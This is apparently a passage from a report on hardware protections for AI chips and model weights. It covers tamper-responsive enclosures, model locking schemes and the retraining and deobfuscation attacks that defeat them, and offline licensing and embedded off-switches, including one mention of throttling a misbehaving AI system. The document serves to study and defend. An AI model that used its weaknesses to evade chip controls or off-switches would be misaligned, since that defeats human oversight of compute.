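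Another option is to derive the key from the enclosure. A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a secret number from tiny variations in a piece of hardware. If that hardware is the enclosure's wall, damaging the wall changes the number and the key is lost. A PUF needs no battery, but producing the key might take seconds, while active sensors can respond within milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest combining the two. The enclosure must still keep probes away while the device uses the key, because the key is then in readable form.

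Petrie and Aarne base their approach to seals on the monitoring of nuclear materials, which relies on tamper-evident seals and round-the-clock cameras. Data centers usually have the cameras already. People can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they would probably find it difficult to do this unnoticed to a large share of the chips in a data center. Seals suit a regulator or treaty partner who can send inspectors and doesn't need to stop misuse immediately.

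### Fitting an enclosure around a GPU

Security modules are small and run cool, whereas Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the same enclosure that protects the chip. The B200 can also get hot enough to affect the calibration of the enclosure's tamper sensors, and its connections to other chips may be more extensive or more delicate than a security module's.

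Petrie and colleagues calculated that if a chip giving off 700 watts were cooled through two centimeters of solid copper, it would run 42°C hotter than the outside of the copper, or at 62°C if the outside stayed at 20°C. That seems tolerable, but a wall full of sensors would probably conduct heat less well than solid copper. Other proposals let air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path inside, or keep a closed loop of liquid in the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside. Petrie and colleagues thought some arrangement of this kind would likely work, but said that specific designs still needed thermal calculations.

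The enclosure could surround one chip, a circuit board, a server, a rack or even an entire data center. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around one model of GPU. But they are more attractive targets, because opening one exposes many chips.

Repairs are another problem with large enclosures, which are more likely to need opening. Suppose, for illustration, that each GPU has a 5% chance of needing hands-on repair in a year. The chance that an enclosure needs to be opened is then 34% with eight GPUs and 97% with 72, the number in one of Nvidia's large racks. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open a closed enclosure, and suggest installing spare chips inside so that the system can keep working after a few failures. This is simpler in Nvidia's racks, where chips connect through a central hub, than in the grids that Google uses for its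 own AI chips, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

With one chip per enclosure, technicians could replace a faulty unit much as they do now, although they couldn't repair it on site without erasing its keys. Seals make repairs easier, but every legitimate repair gives someone an excuse to break a seal, so the owner needs a procedure that prevents repairs from hiding tampering.

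### Cost, time and strength

Petrie and Aarne published the following figures in April 2025:

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Work to adapt existing tamper-evident methods to data-center AI chips | 2–10 person-years |
| Time until a tamper-evident enclosure could be in use | 1–3 years |
| Complete FlexHEG program run by a third party, with a tamper-evident enclosure | $10 million–$100 million |
| Time for chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware to displace older ones in frontier AI development | 3.7–7.9 years |
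| Rise in costs that data-center owners might tolerate | 1–2% normally, 5% if regulation requires it, 20% with high-level support |

The enclosure estimates are for a version that shows tampering but does not erase keys. Petrie and Aarne gave no schedule or budget for an enclosure that erases keys and could withstand an openly hostile state. They suggested making it a separate project if promising approaches emerged, perhaps under a government with access to classified research. They gave this work a lower priority partly because they expected companies to develop tamper resistance commercially to protect their model weights.

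The percentages in the last row are rough guesses of the acceptable cost of an enclosure, not its likely cost. According to the 2024 report, there is no major reason to expect a high cost per enclosure, but this depends on the design. The report's prototype was meant to cost less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor, and was not intended to meet all the security requirements. There is still no reliable public price for a tamper-responsive GPU.

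The long estimate for built-in hardware combines two delays. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the old generation to stop being useful at the frontier. If a manufacturer started work in December 2026, both delays would be over between the summer of 2030 and late 2034. The reports set a goal of having FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, which explains why they consider parts that can be added to existing machines. An attacker can separate these parts from the chip more easily, so this faster option depends more on the enclosure.

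In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether state attackers could defeat the best enclosures, but by April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that such attackers "can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures". In both reports, they judged from the public literature that the best enclosures were very difficult to defeat, and they could not estimate what it would cost a state to break each additional device.

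Deterrence depends on the missing figure, the cost of breaking each enclosure. If it were $1 million, enclosures could still make thousands of captured chips uneconomical to unlock. They would protect model weights much less, because an attacker needs only one complete copy.

The track record is only slightly encouraging. In April 2025, four devices had the highest FIPS rating, all made by IBM or Private Machines, and nobody had publicly broken any of them, though somebody had broken an older IBM device. The lack of public breaks is weak evidence that intelligence agencies can't break these devices, because agencies have no reason to publish their attacks.

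Manufacturers also release little information about how their enclosures work. Petrie and Aarne attribute this to a common reliance on secrecy in hardware security, where attackers have a greater advantage than in cryptography. Secrecy may slow an attacker who has already seized a machine, but it weakens deterrence because potential thieves have less evidence that the enclosure works. Publishing the results of independent attempts to break the enclosures, but not the design details, might be a reasonable compromise.

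### False alarms and power cuts

A sensitive enclosure will sometimes erase its keys when nobody has attacked it. Neither FlexHEG report gives a false-alarm rate. Petrie and colleagues say only that it will depend on how engineers calibrate the sensors and that designers should test it thoroughly. Even a low rate would produce frequent false alarms in a large fleet. If each enclosure had one false alarm in a thousand years on average, an owner of 100,000 enclosures would see about two a week.

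The harm from a false alarm depends on how the device responds. If it only erased keys, the owner could check the device and load new ones, losing some working time and perhaps the results of an unfinished calculation. The check has to be thorough because the alarm may have been real. If the device also erased the key that proves its identity, it may have to go back to the manufacturer for a new one.

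An adversary could also set off alarms deliberately. By triggering thousands of enclosures at once, they could shut down a data center without stealing anything. Petrie and colleagues therefore require the design to resist such large-scale attacks. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce both accidents and sabotage, but it would also make it easier for a careful intruder to avoid detection.

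If the sensors had no backup power, an attacker could unplug the machine, wait for them to stop, and open it undetected. A battery keeps them running, and in the 2024 design, losing battery power also counts as tampering and triggers the response. This protects the secrets, but it means that a neglected battery can trigger the response too, so chips in long storage or slow shipment would need particular care. Putting the battery outside the enclosure makes it easier to replace.

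Ordinary servers already lose the contents of working memory when the power fails. Tamper response adds protection while the machine is still on, and it can also cover keys that must survive a restart, such as those that sign attestation reports.

### Erasing a key or destroying a chip

Erasing the keys protects the model but leaves the thief with a working GPU. That may be enough for an AI company worried about its weights, but it may achieve almost nothing for a government that wants to keep computing power away from a rival, because the rival can wipe the chip and train its own models on it.

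Petrie and Aarne propose permanent disablement for the second case. One method stores electrical energy during normal operation and releases it into the chip as a damaging surge. This needs no change to the main chip, so a manufacturer could add it to an existing design. Another method spreads thousands or millions of tiny one-way switches through the chip. Once set, the switches stop the chip from working. They would be harder to bypass, but engineers have to include them from the beginning. Petrie and colleagues wanted more research on whether an attacker could repair them at scale. The most experimental idea is a reactive material that burns out critical parts of the chip, which raises questions about manufacturing and safety.

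When an alarm destroys the chip instead of erasing its keys, each false alarm loses the owner a GPU. In the fleet of 100,000, two alarms a week would destroy about a hundred chips a year. That may be bearable, but a fault that affected a whole batch, or successful sabotage, could be ruinous. Buyers would have good reason to ask for a much lower false-alarm rate if alarms destroy chips than if they only erase keys.

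A gentler method would be for the manufacturer to encrypt the firmware, the basic software that a chip needs to operate, under a key that tampering erases. The chip would stop working without physical damage, and the manufacturer could restore it if the key was erased by mistake. But if all the chips use the same firmware, an adversary needs only one unencrypted copy to get every captured chip working again. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak such a copy.

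These responses work only if someone opens the enclosure. An army that captures a data center and keeps the power on may be able to keep using the machines, including any model already loaded, without seeing the weights. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips send their owner frequent "all OK" signals, so that the owner investigates if the signals stop. That helps when a single server goes missing, but an investigation won't recover a captured building. To stop working for a captor who never opens it, a chip needs a way to shut itself down, such as an off-switch that acts when its license runs out.

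## Models built to work only on authorized hardware

Even with attested key release, anyone who extracts the decrypted weights from the trusted execution environment (TEE) has a working model. Model locking alters a model so that it works properly only with a secret key or on authorized hardware. A thief may then have all the decrypted weights and still get useless answers.

Suppose one step of a model multiplies two values, 10 and 1, by the weights 2 and 5 and adds the results, giving 25. The owner stores the weights in the wrong order, as 5 and 2, and builds a chip that swaps the two values before multiplying, which again gives 25. Any other chip multiplies without swapping and gets 50 + 2 = 52. The authorized chip never puts the weights back in order, so its memory contains no copy that would work on other chips. A thief could guess a single swap, but a real lock rearranges hundreds or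 thousands of values.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents locks as a complement to trusted execution environments (TEEs). It gives the example of Google, which runs Gemini models inside enclaves on its own chips. The enclaves protect a model while it runs inside them, but not a copy that leaves.

Some researchers use "locking" to mean making a model expensive to adapt to new purposes. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a way to do this to published models that anyone can run. The method would not stop a thief from using a model as it is.

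### Where to put the secret

The simplest locks rely on a small share of a model's weights mattering far more than the rest. Wang and colleagues' scheme, AdaLoc, removes the most influential 5% and keeps them as the key. Without them, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 1.2% on a test with 100 categories, about the same as guessing. For the two-terabyte model in the earlier examples, such a key would take up 100 gigabytes, making it harder to steal than a 32-byte encryption key but also harder to store in protected memory. Once an authorized user restores the missing weights, the model is as easy to copy as any other, just as it would be after decryption.

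A key can be much smaller if it rearranges weights instead of replacing them. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained language models in which a key rearranges about 5% of the weights to unlock extra abilities. Their larger model won more than 85% of comparisons in an instruction-following test with the key, and about 15% without it. The method adds roughly 5% to the cost of training, but developers must build it in from the start because rearranging a finished model's weights destroys its abilities.

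A second approach puts the secret in the input. In *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (2020), the owner transforms the training images with a secret key, and users must transform theirs in the same way. In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to work only on images that carry a small mark derived from a chip's physical fingerprint. One classifier was right 94.13% of the time with the mark and 6.02% without it. The second figure is below the 10% expected from guessing because the training deliberately taught the model wrong answers for unmarked images. The equivalent for a language model is a password in the prompt, which offers weak protection. El Feghali and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few demonstrations were enough to recover the locked abilities.

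The third approach makes the calculation itself depend on the chip, as in the swapping example. In a variant for phones and other personal devices, an ordinary GPU calculates with disguised weights and a small TEE corrects the results. CoreGuard, a scheme covered in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), rearranges a language model's weights so that the model doesn't work without authorization. The most extreme version has no separate file of weights to load, because the weights are part of the chip. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), the company Taalas builds a model's weights permanently into a chip's transistors. But somebody who steals that chip has a working model, and the developer still has to protect the original file.

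### Soft and hard locks

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) divides locks into two types. A soft lock makes unauthorized use slow or inaccurate. A hard lock uses a chip's fingerprint as a cryptographic key, so the model does no better than guessing on any other chip.

Clifford and colleagues' soft locks exploit differences between chips. Some chips run faster when many of a model's weights are zero, and chips differ in the number formats they support. The researchers trained models to be accurate in one setting, such as a particular number format, and inaccurate in another. A locked image classifier scored 78% in the authorized setting and about 1% in the unauthorized one. A language model that judged whether film reviews were favorable fell from 93% to 50%, the same as guessing. The method failed to separate two 8-bit number formats,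 where the lock lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points for authorized users and only 6 or 7 points more for unauthorized users.

A thief can recover the model's accuracy by imitating the authorized chip in software. Clifford and colleagues found that this roughly halved the speed of OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. That slowdown is a small penalty for a valuable model. If the lock doubled the running cost that RAND cited, a thief would have to generate about 16 trillion tokens before the extra expense reached GPT-4's reported training cost.

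The strength of a hard lock depends on how difficult its fingerprint is to guess. One fingerprint that Clifford and colleagues tested counts the clock cycles a GPU needs for a series of additions. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, and some different GPU models share the same one. On a small test model, each guess took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time, so one processor would need 4 to 33 days to try every value. A fingerprint based on tiny variations in the chip's memory has more than 256 bits, which is too many to guess, but it needs firmware support that is currently missing, according to a 2025 poster by Clifford and colleagues.

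These hard locks also restore the original weights in memory when the model loads. They protect the weights if someone steals the file, but not if someone can read the memory of an authorized machine. Clifford and colleagues assume the attacker has no physical access to the authorized hardware, and write that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own.

### Logic locking for language models

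Chip designers have long used logic locking, in which a circuit works correctly only with a secret key. A 2020 scheme called HPNN adapted the idea to neural networks by reversing the signs of selected values. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied HPNN to modern language models and found that the models' performance fell only slightly in most configurations. Models of this size are hard to disable because they have so many parameters that they can still work after a fair amount of damage.

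Li and colleagues therefore designed their lock, LLA, to target outliers, the few unusually large values on which a language model depends heavily. LLA spreads the influence of these values across many positions, so correcting just a few achieves little. It then shuffles the values in small groups and adjusts the stored weights to match. A circuit in the authorized chip applies the correct shuffle during the calculation. Unlike the hard locks above, LLA never restores the original weights.

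They tested it on four models from the Minitron family. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with four possible answers per question.

| Model | Parameters | MMLU score with the key | With wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron 4B | 4 billion | 54.6% | Unusable |
| Llama-3.1 Minitron 4B | 4 billion | 58.2% | Unusable |
| Minitron 8B | 8 billion | 60.9% | Unusable |
| Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B | 8 billion | 65.2% | Unusable |

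With the key, the models score the same as the originals, because the correct shuffle and the adjusted weights cancel out exactly. Li and colleagues called the average result over ten random keys "unusable", and this was true of every configuration they tried.

With a key of 7,168 bits, LLA added less than 0.1% to the number of calculations. That compares well with the slowdowns from confidential computing, but the figure doesn't measure speed. The experiments ran on an ordinary Nvidia GPU without the locking circuit. Existing GPUs all lack this circuit, so chipmakers would have to add it to their designs.

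Li and colleagues also tried to recover the key with two kinds of automated search, with and without a working copy of the model for comparison. They limited each run to two hours and reported the best of three attempts. The search put up to 86% of the values back in their correct places when the lock covered 256 values, but at most 38% when it covered 8,192. A version of the lock that reversed signs, as HPNN does, was much weaker, and for one of the models the search recovered the entire key.

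LLA did better than the older design, but two hours on one workstation is a weak test of what an intelligence agency could do in months with a data center. Li and colleagues expect larger models to be harder to unlock because they have more outliers, which is plausible but untested. They also assume that nobody can read the key out of the chip, so much of the protection still depends on tamper-resistant hardware. If many chips share a key, extracting it from one would unlock the model for all of them. An army that captures an authorized chip along with the locked file has a working model.

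### Can retraining restore a locked model?

A thief may not need the key if some further training repairs the model. Most of the tests use small image classifiers. The table below shows results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, where random guessing scores 10%.

| Lock | Tested by | Accuracy for authorized users | Accuracy without the key after retraining or attack |
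|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | Wang and colleagues | 94.3% | 91.8% |
| NNSplitter | Wang and colleagues | 94.3% | 93.4% |
| CoreLocker | Wang and colleagues | 94.3% | 80.1% |
| AdaLoc | Wang and colleagues | 91.3% | 26.6% |
| Authority Backdoor | Yang and colleagues | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| Authority Backdoor, hardened | Yang and colleagues | 78.5% | 14.2% |

The table may understate the protection offered by AdvParams, NNSplitter and CoreLocker, which look almost worthless in it. Wang and colleagues locked a model that recognized handwritten digits and then retrained it on CIFAR-10, so much of the final accuracy may have come from the new images rather than the locked abilities. Retraining is still a serious problem for owners, who often update their models and could remove the lock by accident. AdaLoc's figure in the table is its worst result against an attacker with up to 20% of the training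 data.

An attacker who knew how the lock worked broke Authority Backdoor without retraining the model, by finding a substitute for the secret mark that restored full accuracy. Yang and colleagues then hardened the lock, which stopped the attack but lowered authorized users' accuracy by about 16 percentage points. On a test with more categories, their accuracy fell from 56% to 19%, while the attacker still reached 13%. Few companies would accept such a loss to protect a model.

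Retraining has had mixed results against other locks. According to *Deep-Lock* (2020), it restored models locked with HPNN to 82.43% accuracy on pictures of clothing and 78.53% on CIFAR-10. Retraining on up to 1,000 images improved models locked with the secret image transformation from 2020, but their accuracy stayed far below the level reached with the correct key. Some models with Clifford and colleagues' soft locks recovered after about five passes through the training data, while others never fully recovered.

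The poster by Clifford and colleagues says retraining takes a similar amount of computing to "initial training", which could mislead readers thinking of frontier models. The paper compares retraining to fine-tuning an existing model for a particular task, which takes far less computing than training a large model from scratch. For LLA, Li and colleagues argue that retraining with the wrong key can take more computing than starting from scratch, but they did not measure this. They concede that an attacker with enough computing power might get around the lock through distillation.

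Researchers have also found weaknesses in schemes that disguise a model's weights. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a weakness shared by several recent schemes, tested on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that broke ArrowCloak, a scheme published the year before. The attack needed neither training data nor access to the working model, and the rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. Both attacks assume that the owner adapted a public model, so a developer that has never published an earlier version of its model would be less exposed.

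Retraining takes data, computing power and skilled staff. A criminal group may have none of these, so a lock could greatly increase what it would have to spend to get a stolen model working. A rival AI company or a state with its own AI program already has all three, and would probably find retraining the stolen model much cheaper than training a comparable one.

### From test models to frontier models

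The largest models in the LLA tests have 8 billion parameters, and El Feghali and colleagues' largest has 650 million. MiniMax-M2.7, the model in the earlier speed tests, is 29 times the size of the larger Minitrons. Clifford and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers were already training models with more than a trillion parameters, more than 125 times as many as the largest LLA models. Larger models may well be easier to defend, as Li and colleagues expect, but they might also have more ways to work around the damage. Nobody has published a test that would show which effect is stronger.

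No leading AI company is publicly known to lock its models in this way. Two of the eight people who wrote the Clifford paper worked at Google DeepMind, which shows some interest but not that Google uses the method. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked the most important work in AI security, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, while model locking was not in the top ten. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposal for the highest level of protection, would keep weights on isolated networks inside guarded buildings.

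This preference makes sense for companies that run their best models on servers, where they can use TEEs and control who gets near the machines. Locks are more useful to a developer that must put its weights on customers' devices, but those models are usually smaller and less attractive to a state.

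## Chips that stop without a fresh license

Locking a model's weights doesn't stop a thief from running other models on a stolen chip, but offline licensing can. An offline license is a signed permission that lets a chip do a set amount of work without a constant connection. After that, the chip needs another license, which the issuing organization, called the authorizer, can refuse to send. A prepaid electricity meter works in much the same way.

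James Petrie, the lead writer of both reports on enclosures, has published two detailed designs. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes one that chipmakers could add to existing chips through a firmware update. The second, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), would have to be built into new chips. It should be much harder to defeat, but no chip on sale is publicly known to have it.

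### How the allowance works

The embedded version follows a simple cycle:

1. The chip generates a nonce, and its owner passes the nonce to the authorizer.
2. The authorizer signs a license for that nonce with a private key and sends it back.
3. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation takes one from the allowance.
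5. At zero, the chip stops until a new license arrives.

Because of the nonce, the owner can't use a license twice or share it between chips.

The design is a dead man's switch, like the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go. Petrie points out that no shutdown signal can reliably reach a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. With a dead man's switch, isolating the chip also keeps it from getting the next license it needs to keep running.

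Honest owners can keep their chips disconnected too, because they could receive the license on a physical drive, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) both note.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a licensing system into the license, a meter, and a throttling action, which is whatever the chip does when the license runs out. The meter could count running time, energy, calculations or data sent to memory, and modern GPUs already track many of these. Petrie's firmware version counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can count them and the total closely tracks how long the chip has been running. The sample license in Petrie's 2024 paper allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just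 under eight days at an illustrative speed of 1.5 billion cycles a second.

A chip without a fresh license could slow down instead of stopping. In RAND's version of offline licensing, an unlicensed GPU would fall back to 1% of its normal performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). At that speed, 10,000 stolen chips would do the work of 100 licensed ones.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated milder restrictions on a GPU's internal memory system. The strongest restriction reduced performance by up to 80%. That may be enough for their purpose of slowing down a misbehaving AI system while people investigate. It would be a weak defense against smuggling, because 10,000 chips running at a fifth of their normal speed can still do the work of 2,000.

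### A firmware update for existing chips

The firmware version needs three security features. Firmware verification makes the chip reject any firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an older version that has no licensing. Secure memory stores the chip's ID and a record of used licenses. It keeps its contents without power, and the owner can't easily alter it. Nvidia's product literature implies that the H100 has all three features, though Petrie could not tell how much of the secure memory was free.

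The amount of free memory matters because this version normally relies on a stored record instead of nonces. Every license has a number, and the chip accepts only numbers higher than the last one it used. Petrie suggests keeping the record in eFuses, which a chip can blow but not restore, and guesses that tens or hundreds of bits might be available. If a chip had 50 free bits and each license used one, licenses would have to last 36 days to cover five years of use. A stolen chip could then run for about five weeks. As a fallback, the chip could request a license at every start with a fresh random number, much as the embedded version does. This removes the need for a record but makes the system more complicated.

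Owners could also store several licenses on a chip, so that it keeps working while they fetch the next one. But the stored licenses would also keep a stolen chip working, and some owners might save them up in case regulators ever stopped issuing new ones. Petrie proposes that regulators ask for an attestation that the chip has used its old licenses before issuing more.

Petrie thinks a regulator should decide who gets licenses, because a chipmaker might worry about bad publicity from refusing a customer. The chipmaker could still deliver approved licenses through its existing servers.

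The main attraction of using an update is speed. Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six months for a sturdier version and, at best, a year until deployment, compared with two to four years for a hardware-based system. Owners of chips already sold would have to install the update. Governments could require this by law or make it a condition of buying more chips, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. None of these measures would give someone holding smuggled chips a reason to install it, so the update would mostly protect against future diversion.

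The firmware version has several single points of failure. If a signed release contains a serious flaw, any chip still on that release remains vulnerable indefinitely. If the manufacturer's signing key leaked, attackers could pass off their own firmware as genuine. Physical attacks are also possible, although Petrie expects they might require expensive equipment and be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

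### Ten thousand switches on one chip

The embedded version spreads the check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block has its own nonce and allowance and performs a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. Without a license, the block stops doing this work and the chip's calculations fail. An attacker has to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual situation in security, where a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once.

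Most of a block consists of a circuit that checks signatures made with ECDSA, a widely used signature method. This circuit needs fewer than 9,000 logic gates, at about four transistors each. With the other parts included, Petrie arrives at roughly 40,000 transistors per block:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would take up about 0.5% of the chip, assuming area rises in proportion to the number of transistors. The estimate excludes design work and the circuits that collect nonces and deliver licenses. Petrie accepts that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's layout.

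If a block ever generated the same nonce twice, an old license would work again. A nonce has 128 bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A footnote in the 2025 paper estimates how many licenses the authorizer might already have issued:

1,000 blocks × 1 million chips × 2 licenses a day × 5 years × 365 days = 3.65 trillion

The paper prints the total as 36 trillion, which is ten times too high. That total would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, so Petrie may have changed one number and not the other. The error doesn't matter in practice, because the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier license is negligible either way: about 1 in 10^26 with the corrected total and 1 in 10^25 with the printed one. A match would also unlock only one block.

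Petrie also estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces per request. This again fits 1,000 blocks better than 10,000, which would need 160 kilobytes. Petrie acknowledges that owners of isolated data centers may object even to the smaller amount, because the nonces could hide stolen data. Encrypted data looks like random numbers, and 10 kilobytes can hold about 300 of the 32-byte keys that protect a model's weights.

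The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, so a thief who unplugs a chip to carry it away needs a new license to use it again. An army that captures a data center and keeps the power on can use whatever allowance remains, but the chips then stop even if nobody touches them, which an enclosure can't do. With two licenses a day, as in the footnote, the army would have about 12 hours. The firmware version also loses the rest of its current license when the power goes off, but it is weaker because it can start again with any unused license in its memory.

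Honest owners also need fresh licenses after every power cut. If each block needs its own license, a data center with 100,000 chips and 10,000 blocks per chip needs a billion licenses before it can fully restart. Petrie doesn't estimate how long this would take. O'Gara and colleagues list how to license hundreds of thousands of chips as an open question.

Ansari compares the embedded blocks with the single supervising processor in a FlexHEG enclosure. The blocks provide redundancy, but they are exposed across the whole surface of the chip. The single processor is easier to protect physically, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole system. Nobody has published how much this processor would slow the chip. Designers could combine the two, since Petrie lists secure enclosures among the extra defenses for the blocks.

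### The cost of unlocking 10,000 chips

The embedded version mainly aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. The main adversary in Petrie's threat model is a covert project outside government with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. A more ambitious aim is to withstand a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them, perhaps using secret knowledge of flaws in the cryptography.

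This goal depends on how much an attacker must spend on each additional chip. Suppose a smuggler values a working chip at $40,000, so that 10,000 chips are worth $400 million. A firmware flaw might cost $20 million to find and almost nothing to reuse, or about $2,000 per chip. If the embedded version cost the same $20 million to understand, plus $50,000 of laboratory work per chip, the total would be $520 million, more than the chips are worth.

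These prices are invented, because nobody has published real ones. But the embedded version is meant to impose a high cost on attackers for each chip. An attacker who tried to alter the blocks physically would have to make thousands of precise changes to every chip, and Petrie notes that most common editing tools are too coarse for the latest chips. A state that can't get chips any other way might still value them far more than a smuggler would.

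Having many blocks also helps less if they share a weakness. If ten thousand blocks use the same circuit, someone who found a way to forge licenses for one could do it for all of them. Petrie therefore recommends putting several different block designs in each chip.

Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, judge that firmware licenses on current chips are "very unlikely to be secure against state actors". They assume that the most capable states have physical access to the chips and may spend billions of dollars. They give this judgment in a table without a detailed argument, but Petrie concedes in a 2025 paper that sophisticated physical attacks could defeat firmware licensing.

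Scher and Thiergart suggest that security cameras and other tamper-evident measures might make up for the weakness, but these measures, like seals, depend on inspectors who can get into the data center.

O'Gara and colleagues use an earlier scale to distinguish adversaries who spend little and fear being caught, those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who don't mind being caught. Firmware licenses look like a reasonable obstacle to a company that spends little and has a reputation to lose. The embedded version is aimed mainly at well-funded projects that want to stay hidden. Neither has been tested against a state working openly.

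### Lost and stolen keys

Anyone who steals the authorizer's private key can sign unlimited licenses, however well the chips are made, and destroying every copy of the key permanently disables the chips that depend on it. Petrie recommends keeping the keys in hardware security modules, storing encrypted backups in several places, and requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the keys. Each backup makes losing the key less likely but gives thieves another copy to steal.

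Sharing control over licensing among several regulators makes theft harder without relying on one perfectly guarded building. Petrie (2024) gives the example of requiring signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators. With nine regulators, a thief would need six keys, and licensing could continue after three regulators had lost theirs. But any four regulators could block all licenses by refusing to sign.

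The choice of key holders is therefore a political decision too. *Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority, and that custody of the key is a basic assumption of the system. Ansari rates multi-party approval of training runs as "speculative", the lowest of four grades. Nobody has built a prototype, and it isn't settled how the signatories should be chosen or what happens if one doesn't respond.

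Recovering from a theft of the authorizer's private key would also be difficult. In the firmware version, the chip stores the matching public key in its firmware, so an update can replace it, but a thief will not install the update. In the embedded version, the public key is part of the circuit. This prevents tampering, but it also prevents anyone from replacing the key, so the chips would accept forged licenses for as long as they work.

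Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were split evenly among ten keys, the theft of one key would expose 100,000 of them. This helps only if the authorizer stores the keys separately, because a thief who found all ten in one vault could unlock every chip.

### Outages, altered chips and old cryptography

If the connection to the authorizer fails, honest users run out of licenses. Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. Longer licenses also help thieves. An army that captured 10,000 chips with fresh 12-hour licenses could get 120,000 chip-hours out of them, or 1.2 million if the licenses lasted five days.

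A long license doesn't protect against a power cut, because the embedded version loses its whole allowance when the power goes out. If a storm took out both power and communications, the data center would stay idle after the power returned. A courier would have to carry the new nonces to the authorizer and bring the licenses back.

Supply-chain tampering is harder to detect. Somebody involved in designing or manufacturing the chip could weaken the blocks or add a hidden way around them. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips. If an adversary had altered 10,000 chips out of a million, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If the adversary had altered only 1,000, the sample would need about 3,000 chips to have the same chance of including one.

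The calculation assumes that inspectors recognize an alteration when they see it. They may miss one that was already in the design, because every chip will then look the same. Petrie's threat model allows for states that take part in chip design and manufacturing. Scher and Thiergart say the parties to a treaty that relies on such chips might need to examine each other's designs and test the finished chips.

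A design mistake could do as much damage as sabotage, since a faulty block could stop chips that have valid licenses. Petrie thinks manufacturers can control this risk with the methods they already use for other components. A fault in the block would still be harder to fix than one in firmware, because an update can't change the circuit.

ECDSA is one of the elliptic-curve methods that quantum computers threaten, so the NSA's warning about hardware that owners cannot update applies here too. Petrie suggests including some blocks that use quantum-resistant signatures and others that use AES with a 256-bit secret key. If 1,000 of a chip's 10,000 blocks used a different method, a break in ECDSA would still leave those essential blocks locked.

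Some blocks could avoid cryptography altogether. Each would contain 10,000 secret bits that the authorizer also knows, and a valid license would have to reveal 50 of them, chosen at random. The block would become less secure as licenses revealed more of the bits. After about 100 licenses over five years, the authorizer could have revealed half the secret, and Petrie estimates that an attacker could then guess a valid license in about a year.

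A block that uses AES or secret bits contains a secret worth extracting, whereas an ECDSA block contains only a public key, which is useless to a thief. Petrie would give each block a different secret, so that extracting one doesn't unlock the rest. The authorizer would then have to store and protect an enormous number of secrets.

### What exists in late 2026

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a finished AI chip with an embedded off-switch. In April 2026, Ansari classed embedded off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in its plan for a worldwide pause on the largest training runs, but says that some of its mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready to deploy.

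In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed chips with an "operating license". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described this as a proposal in September 2026. James Petrie's current projects at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute include building off-switches for AI chips, according to his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile.

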